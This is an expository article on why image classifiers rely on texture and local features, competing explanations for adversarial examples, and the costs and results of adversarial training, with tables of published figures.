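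A network may also contain information about shape that has little influence on its answer. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or texture of cue-conflict images from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. The classifiers identified shape correctly 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy for shape fell after the network averaged its features over all positions, so some of the information about shape was lost before the final answer.

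The evidence best fits the standard ResNet-50 relying heavily on local features a few dozen pixels wide, many of them object parts or pieces of contour, and weakly on how those features are arranged. Fine texture contributes but can't explain the collapse in accuracy by itself.

### How much depends on the training recipe

Hermann and colleagues tested how training augmentations affect shape bias. They started with an ordinary ResNet-50 and added one change at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes above it.

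| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Random colour changes | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Changes applied to more of the images | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Ordinary training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often cuts off most of the object's outline but keeps its texture, so the network learns to rely more on texture. Larger crops made the outline more useful, while colour changes, blur and noise made surface detail less dependable.

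The share of images the network classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, and the share it classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

The training objective affected shape bias less than the augmentations did. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels by matching augmented versions of the same image, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, while training with labels and the same augmentations gave 40.4%.

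The training recipe also has a large effect on shuffling, as the gap between the two ResNet-50s on the 6×6 grid shows. CutMix, the cut-and-paste augmentation, may be an especially important part of the recipe. It appears in the listed training settings of all seven networks that kept at least 60% of their accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' comparison. Of the five that kept less than 45%, only ConvMixer had trained with it. The 12 networks differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. If CutMix is the cause, the modern networks may do better partly because they trained on cut-up images.

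Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. They compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, and those trained with mixed or masked images scored higher on both shape and texture. The test images contained no shuffled patches.

### Data and architecture

Changing the training images can change which features a network uses, even when its architecture stays the same, as with the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same basic augmentations on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images. Networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when shape was suppressed. Those for aerial images were most sensitive to the loss of texture, and those for medical images depended more on colour. This makes sense because a field or a forest seen from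 above is largely a texture, and colour helps doctors recognise some skin conditions and stained tissue.

Architecture had smaller effects in the most controlled comparison. Hermann and colleagues used the same settings to train an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version with local attention in place of convolution. Shape bias was 23.2% for the ordinary network and 20.2% for the attention version, so convolution does not seem to be the main cause of texture bias.

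Architecture may still matter for shuffling. EfficientNet kept only 24.0% of its accuracy on the 6×6 grid, although it was trained with 300 million additional images and many augmentations. ConvMixer kept 43.7% despite a modern training recipe that included CutMix. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally tolerated both blur and bending better than convolutional networks, but the models' training also differed.

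The kind of attention may matter too. In Kim and colleagues' test, the transformers Swin and CMT recognised shapes better than the ordinary ViT. Both first combine information within small regions and then relate larger ones, and CMT uses convolution for the first step. A network that uses convolution can therefore recognise shapes well, at least when another part of it can relate distant regions.

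## Why small perturbations change the answer

Fine shuffling destroys many of the features a network relies on. An adversarial perturbation of 4/255 barely changes the image, so its effect needs a different explanation. Researchers have proposed explanations for how tiny changes add up inside a network and for why training produces networks in which this happens. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

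### Linearity

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that misclassified images lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among correctly classified ones, as rational numbers are among the real numbers. This did not explain why training would create such pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation that requires only a weighted sum of many inputs.

A linear classifier's score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ plus a constant. As in the three-pixel example, the strongest attack under an L∞ budget changes every input by ε, and each change moves the score by ε times the absolute value of that input's weight. For n inputs, this gives

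largest change = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

With n weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can change the score by up to εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. For an image with 150,528 values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 4/255, the score can change by about 23.6. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical change is εm√n, or about 0.06, which is 388 times smaller.

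Deep networks are nonlinear, but they consist largely of linear pieces, because their activation functions often replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers choose such components because they make networks easier to train. If networks behave almost linearly near an image, a single step along the sign of the gradient should often fool them, while random noise should not. Perturbations should also transfer between networks trained for the same task, since these learn similar weights.

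The evidence partly supports these predictions. A single step with a budget of 0.25 made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of digits. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. The error rate under attack was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. However, 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, so these perturbations are easy to see. On ImageNet, ten small steps fooled a ResNet-50 about twice as often as a single step did, so the gradient must change a lot within the budget.

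*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly by finding every linear piece on the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and gradient-sign directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. This contradicts the strict claim that the network is linear around the image. The network could still be approximately linear there, because neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes, and the sum above requires only roughly constant slopes.

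### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the number of inputs explains less of the sensitivity to small perturbations than it seems to. The largest possible change in the score grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score itself if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between the two then stays constant.

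One test of whether more input pixels make a classifier easier to fool used two linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. One classified images 28 pixels wide, and the other classified the same images enlarged to 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required a perturbation with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier with 51 times as many inputs was no easier to fool. However, enlarging an image adds almost no information, so the result may not hold where the extra pixels carry new detail.

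Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. Changing its answer requires shifting the right half past mid-grey, which a person would notice too. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can therefore be robust, and its vulnerability depends on how its weights relate to the images.

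One explanation is that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The boundary between two classes can tilt along a direction in which the images hardly vary without changing how the classifier labels them. But the tilt brings the boundary closer to every image, so a smaller perturbation can push an image across it.

Suppose the images have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and the boundary's tilt towards the second direction increases from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the images change class, according to Tanay and Griffin's formula. But for an image one unit from the centre along the first direction, the distance to the boundary falls from cos 9° ≈ 0.99 to cos 81° ≈ 0.16. Accuracy on an ordinary test would hardly change, while an attacker would need a perturbation only one-sixth as large.

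In their experiments, linear classifiers tilted more when training limited the size of the weights less, which let the classifiers fit accidental patterns in the training set. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The main difficulty with the tilting explanation is that it predicts that adversarial perturbations move images out of the region where natural images lie, but Salvatore and colleagues cite work by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that also found adversarial examples inside that region.

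### The patterns that convolution amplifies

The linear argument does not show what the harmful directions look like. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) derived from the structure of the layers that a convolutional network's natural sensitive directions are Fourier patterns, which are regular waves of light and dark with a fixed spacing and angle.

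A convolution adds up shifted and weighted copies of its input. Shifting a wave gives another wave with the same spacing, and so does adding such waves together. The layer can therefore change a wave's strength and position but not its spacing. Take a row of pixels and the filter (−1, 2, −1):

| Input | Output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0, … | 2, 0, −2, 0, … | 2 |
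| 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 4, −4, 4, −4, … | 4 |

Any pattern is a sum of waves, and the layer multiplies each wave by its own factor. So among perturbations of equal L2 size, the wave with the largest factor changes the output most. Over several layers the factors multiply. Applying this filter twice amplifies the finest wave 16 times and the middle one four times, so the gap between them grows with depth.

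Tsuzuku and Sato proved that this holds for colour images, where the wave appears in a fixed mixture of the channels, and for networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A layer with stride above 1 mixes a few related waves. The proofs assume that images wrap around at the edges and that the network never replaces negative numbers with zero. Real networks violate both assumptions, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested real networks too.

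A single wave was chosen for all of ImageNet and added to every image at a strength of 10/255. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

| Perturbation | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.5 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| One Fourier wave | 38.7 | 49.7 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Best of several published universal perturbations | 49.7 | 64.8 | 45.5 | 56.0 |

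A single wave, chosen without access to the network's weights, had most of the effect of a pattern computed from the network's gradients. The striped look of universal perturbations and the success of Gabor noise both fit this explanation. A fully connected network was not comparably sensitive on most datasets, which suggests that convolution is responsible. But the two kinds of network also differ in depth and accuracy, and the waves also had little effect on three of the four convolutional networks tested on MNIST.

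The linear classifiers discussed above have adversarial examples without convolution, so convolution can't be the general cause. It also doesn't determine by itself which waves do the most harm. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that this depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

### Attacks are not confined to fine detail

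Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave at a time to test images and mapped the error rate for each spacing and angle. Standard networks were sensitive to all but the broadest waves. This result challenged the common belief that adversarial perturbations consist of very fine detail, which a defender could remove by blurring or compressing the image.

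Tsuzuku and Sato, by contrast, found ImageNet networks fairly resistant to the finest waves and most sensitive to intermediate ones. The results are compatible because Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map only covers waves of up to about 31 cycles across the image, while a 224-pixel image can contain waves of up to 112 cycles.

Yin and colleagues also ran PGD on a standard CIFAR-10 network and found that its perturbations were spread almost evenly across waves of all spacings. The perturbations therefore contain a larger share of fine detail than natural images, which consist mainly of broad variations. Compression fails as a defence because removing the fine detail still leaves an attacker many other directions in which to change the image.

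Another of their experiments bears on where the sensitivity comes from. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on images filtered to keep only very fine detail. People could see almost nothing in these images until the researchers amplified the contrast, yet the networks classified over 50% of them correctly. Directions in which natural images vary little can therefore carry a lot of information about the class, and a network that uses them gains accuracy.

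### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this the centre of their explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has done the worst possible within the budget:

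average of [ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 on ordinary images and an attacker can lower that average by 2. Under attack the average is −1.5, so the feature now indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a network will rely on this one if it helps.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

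1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the new class. To a person, a picture of a dog now carries the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

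One version assigned the new class at random. The other used a fixed rule, so that every dog was relabeled as a cat, for example. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images. The ImageNet column uses a simplified version of the dataset with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random new class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
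| Perturbed, new class by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible content would call every dog a cat and get almost every test image wrong. The network reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, which means it learned "cat" largely from the perturbations and that what it learned also applies to real cats.

This account explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

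In their other main experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. This result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They report that the rebuilt images still contain fragile features.

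### Replies to the wrong-label experiment

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments, which changed the interpretation of the findings more than the findings themselves. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, initially doubted the wrong-label experiment but repeated it successfully.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. When the new classes were random, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images, so some of the accuracy in that version comes from robust features. When the new classes followed the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the more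 important result.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that carry no useful features. The attack pushes one ResNet-18 towards a wrong class while keeping ten other ResNet-18s on the right answer. It still fooled its target 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network it produced the chosen wrong class in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-label experiment with the fixed rule:

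| Perturbations used for training | Correct class on ordinary images | Class given by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned from the visible content and applied the false rule. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a single network. (The PGD figure is lower than the 43.7% above, but this test used an L∞ budget of 8/255.)

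Nakkiran also trained a vulnerable network on data with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand perturbations of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every image after a perturbation of 0.01. A ResNet-18 trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

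Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that fragile features were the only cause. As long as such features exist and training rewards their use, removing the quirks will not solve the problem. In *Discussion and Author Responses* they add that the data may contain a fragile feature that not every architecture learns.

Eric Wallace's comment raises a different doubt by showing that a network can also learn to classify ordinary images from another network's mistakes, or from the other network's predictions on an unrelated set of images. Wrong labels from a trained network evidently carry information about what that network has learned. The perturbations may therefore pass on the first network's way of classifying images, and not only separate features of the data.

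### Are the fragile features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should help under more than one kind of training. They made CIFAR-10 images containing mainly robust or mainly fragile features, and trained networks on them with labels and by three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. In the worst case across the four methods, networks trained on robust features reached 79% of the accuracy of networks trained the same way on the original images, while those trained on fragile features reached 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

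That conclusion depends on where the features came from. The researchers extracted them from a network trained with labels, so the images contain whatever such a network responds to. A network trained without labels might learn different fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features predict labels, which this result doesn't contradict.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features may respond to small, informative parts of objects that people also use to recognize them, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This hypothesis would fit the evidence from shuffled images that standard networks rely on small local features, but the wrong-label experiment can't test it.

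Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks use features and how often quirks. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. They measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output, then divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 0 means that the perturbation works only on the attacked network, and a result near 1 means that the other networks also assign the image to a different class. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful perturbations at small budgets used quirks, while most at larger budgets used shared features.

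Perturbations that rely on a network's quirks are also easily disrupted. Crawford and colleagues took images perturbed by up to 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes from the network's training. The network still assigned the attacker's label to 95.1% of the ordinary PGD images, but to only 3.9% of the images built not to transfer to other networks. It classified 85.7% of those non-transferring images correctly.

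However, the measure is limited because the four comparison networks share the attacked network's architecture. If convolution makes all of them sensitive to the same waves, a perturbation made of those waves will score as a shared feature even if it carries no information about the class.

### Errors in high dimensions

Another group of explanations relies on the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. In such a space, even a small set of errors is close to almost every point. Salvatore and colleagues trace one version of this explanation to *Adversarial Spheres* by Gilmer and colleagues (2018).

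Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a sphere with radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. The errors are furthest from the other points if they form a single round cap. Even then, a typical point is only about 2.33/√3,072 ≈ 0.04 from the cap, although two random points are about 1.41 apart.

A related argument, which Salvatore and colleagues credit to Ford and colleagues (2019), connects adversarial examples to mistakes on noisy images. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The noise has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5. If the boundary near the image is flat, only the part of the noise that points towards it matters, and the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, which is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23. An adversarial perturbation can then be 24 times smaller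 than the noise.

These arguments show that a low error rate and high robust accuracy are very different requirements, but they don't explain why a network makes errors. They would apply equally to people, who look at the same number of pixels, unless people make such errors far less often.

### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues shift attention from the dimensions of the image to those of the class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes that mark. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio:

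d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. Equal variance in three directions gives d = 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the dimension d of a class is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class, d is about 10, or about 20 when estimated from the distances between neighbouring samples. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, d exceeds 130,000 out of 150,528. For the CLIP network, d is similar for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of image space that every image lies close to every class.

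To connect dimension with distance, they replace the class by a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The squared difference between the random image and the centre of the ellipsoid averages 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so the whole difference counts there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers R of that length, where R is the root mean square of its radii.

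Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509. With d = 3,072, the first term disappears and the formula gives about 11. They report about 50, which matches an exact calculation for such an ellipsoid. The formula's value is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball.

Both figures are far below 509, but they are still too large to explain adversarial examples. A perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of at most 3. In the model, distance falls as dimension rises, but the evidence for real networks comes from measurements.

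### The test on 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to above 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, averaging about 250 dimensions in the most robust. The squared distance from random noise to a class rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional classes to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern, and a smaller test on ImageNet showed the same trend.

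Samples from most networks look like noise, but a network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, in classes with 80, 133 and 140 dimensions.

The correlation is clear, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. The experiment didn't vary a network's dimension while holding the rest of its training fixed, so adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the lower dimension.

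The sampling method also links the measured dimension to the measured distance. Each sample starts as random noise, so if a tiny change is enough to reach a probability of 0.9, the sample is still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the standard network's 3,060. The high dimension is therefore partly a consequence of the short distance it is supposed to explain. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional classes without showing them adversarial examples, then measure their robust accuracy.

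### Features that share units

The most recent explanation concerns how a network stores its features. If it needs more features than it has units, it can represent each feature as a direction across many units. The directions then can't all be at right angles, and an active feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

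aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

When features overlap, each active feature slightly changes the readings for the others, and the sum of these changes to a reading is called interference. Interference stays small on natural images because only a few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore weak activations. An attacker can choose combinations of features that natural images never produce. For example, if 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat".

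*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that the mathematics behind such compact storage guarantees accurate readings only for random combinations of features, not for deliberately chosen ones. It cites 2022 work as showing in toy models that interference makes attacks possible, and argues that an attacker can exploit this interference at every layer of a larger network.

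*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is normal in widely used networks. ResNet-18, for instance, computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers, so the class directions must overlap.

That overlap can't be the whole cause. A CIFAR-10 network has ten classes and usually hundreds of numbers in its last layer, so the class directions don't have to overlap, yet a standard network has a robust accuracy of 0%. Any harmful interference in such a network would have to arise among features in earlier layers. Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled a classifier with no hidden layers, and therefore no hidden features, on 99.9% of MNIST digits, although the perturbations were large enough to see.

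### Telling the explanations apart

The linearity account is compatible with all the others. It describes how many small changes to the input add up, whatever produced the pattern of weights that an attacker can exploit. Convolution can make a network especially sensitive to certain wave patterns while the network also relies on fragile features, and interference can add to both effects.

The boundary-tilting and fragile-feature explanations predict different results in the wrong-label experiment. In pure tilting, the perturbation moves the image in a direction unrelated to its class. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a similar case, in which a robust feature becomes fragile only because a useless one is mixed into it. A network trained on pure-tilting perturbations with the fixed rule should learn the visible content and fail on ordinary images. Nakkiran's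 perturbations gave that result, but PGD perturbations didn't. Ordinary attacks therefore make substantial use of features that predict the class, and tilting or overfitting better explains the quirks.

It is less certain whether shared perturbations come from the data or from convolution. One test would be to repeat the wrong-label experiment with fully connected networks or vision transformers as the learners. If they also learned to classify ordinary images from perturbations made on a convolutional network, the useful information would have to be in the data. Existing transfer results are mixed. Perturbations from plain gradient steps on a ResNet-50 rarely fooled a vision transformer, but those from the strongest transfer method usually did.

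The superposition explanation can be tested by varying the number of features per unit. If interference is a major cause, networks that have to store more features in the same number of units should be less robust, even when the images contain the same fragile features.

Training a few more copies of a network from different random starting weights can separate its quirks from features the copies share. If most perturbations made for the original network within the chosen size limit fail on the copies, they exploit accidents of one training run. If most of them succeed, retraining the network the same way will probably reproduce the weakness, so the training has to change.

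## What adversarial training changes and what it leaves

Adversarial training is the usual way to train a network to withstand small perturbations. The trainer perturbs each training image to fool the current network, then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. At the usual perturbation budgets, this has raised robust accuracy from about zero to more than 70% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also changes how networks respond to shuffled patches, so it can help show whether the two failures share a cause.

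### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network and E the average over the training images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with an attack, usually PGD. One training step works as follows:

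1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run a few PGD steps on each image to raise its loss.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Keep the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and repeat with the next batch.

The three-pixel classifier used earlier to explain attacks had weights (2, −1, 1) and a constant of −1.1. An L∞ perturbation of 0.05 lowered the score of a cat image to −0.1, which changed its classification to "dog". One weight update on the perturbed image, with a step size of 0.2 and two-class cross-entropy loss, changes the weights to about (2.05, −0.95, 1.06) and the constant to about −1.00. The perturbed image now scores 0.08. Because the weights have kept their signs, this perturbation is still the worst one within the 0.05 limit, so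 the classifier now labels the image "cat" under every perturbation within that limit. In a deep network, an update can make a different perturbation the worst one, so the trainer has to rerun the attack at every step.

A linear classifier also shows how adversarial training discourages fragile features. Suppose one pixel is on average 0.02 brighter than mid-grey in cat images and 0.02 darker in dog images. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can more than reverse this offset, so under attack each unit of weight on the pixel lowers the average margin by 0.011. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero. A pixel with an average offset of 0.2 remains useful because the attacker can remove only a small part of it.

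### The cost in computation

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, since both pass the image forwards through the network and the gradient backwards. Training with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about four times as much with three steps and 21 times as much with the 20 steps that Zhang and Zhu used. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

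To reduce computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on images 112 pixels wide with a single attack step, then finished with a short stage on 224-pixel images with three steps. For a ViT-B/16, they report that using the smaller images cut computation by 75% and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on ordinary images and 2.0 points under PGD. This made it practical to train a transformer with a billion weights on more than five billion image samples, though this still took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best network on ImageNet.

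Using a single attack step throughout training takes less computation but can fail completely. Zhang and Zhu trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255. It classified 66.21% of ordinary images correctly but 0.01% under PGD. The network trained with PGD at the same perturbation limit classified 54.42% of ordinary images correctly and 14.25% under PGD. On Caltech-256, single-step training gave some robustness, with 20.02% accuracy under PGD compared with 31.16% for PGD training.

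### The cost in accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images, but papers that propose them often leave out the accuracy of a comparable standard network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 networks. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on ordinary images, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Compared with the same or a similar architecture | Compared with the best standard network |
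|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −29.5 |

The comparison by architecture is the better measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best standard networks are often larger or use other designs. It is still approximate, because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published sources and about half of the matches are with a related architecture instead of the same one. Counting only exact matches reduces the difference on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points.

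*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a more direct comparison because it applied both standard and adversarial training to the same three transformers on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was between 80.36% and 82.65% with standard training and about 10 points lower with adversarial training.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images also depends on the perturbation budget and the training data. On Caltech-256, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Zhang and Zhu's network by about 4 points at a budget of 1/255 and 17 points at 8/255. More data can recover much of the loss. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of real and diffusion-generated images. With real images alone, it scored 77.16% on ordinary test images and 56.85%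 under PGD. When 90% of the training images were generated, it scored 94.40% and 73.77%.

### Current robust accuracy

The RobustBench benchmark ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under any accepted attack. As of April 2026, its CIFAR-10 leader was a convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16. Another WideResNet leads its CIFAR-100 list. Wu and colleagues report higher figures on both datasets for a transformer. The table gives accuracy in per cent at perturbation sizes of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

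| Dataset | Network | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| | WideResNet-34-10, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 82.45 | 44.07 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L (2023) | 78.0 | 58.5 |
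| | Swin-L with MeanSparse (2024) | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| | ViT-g/14 (2024) | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The ViT-g/14 is the billion-weight transformer that Wang and colleagues trained. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that ConvNeXt-L classifies 78.8% of ordinary images correctly, and 60.1% under AutoAttack. They used 1,000 images, so their robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The figures in the table come from 5,000 images.

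The 62.12% robust accuracy reported for MeanSparse on ImageNet may be too high, because it was measured with AutoAttack. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to raise the robust accuracy of WideResNet-94-16 to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10%, below the same network's score without MeanSparse.

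Transformers lead on ImageNet partly because of scale. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of network with their two-stage method on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2% under PGD and ViT-B/16 scored 52.5%. With larger networks and an additional 400 million images from the web, the transformer scored 62.2% and ConvNeXt 58.5%.

### Shuffled patches after adversarial training

Reliance on small local features might make a network both sensitive to small perturbations and tolerant of shuffled patches. If so, training that makes these features less useful should make the network more robust to perturbations and less tolerant of shuffling.

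Zhang and Zhu's results on Caltech-256 fit this prediction. The table shows each ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary images and under PGD at 8/255, and the percentage of its correctly classified images that it still classified correctly after shuffling.

| Training | Ordinary images | Under PGD | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32 | 0 | 84.76 | 51.50 | 10.84 |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.04 | 0 | 75.59 | 33.41 | 6.03 |
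| Adversarial, 1/255 | 79.11 | 1.70 | 78.11 | 35.03 | 8.42 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 76.51 | 7.51 | 74.25 | 30.77 | 9.00 |
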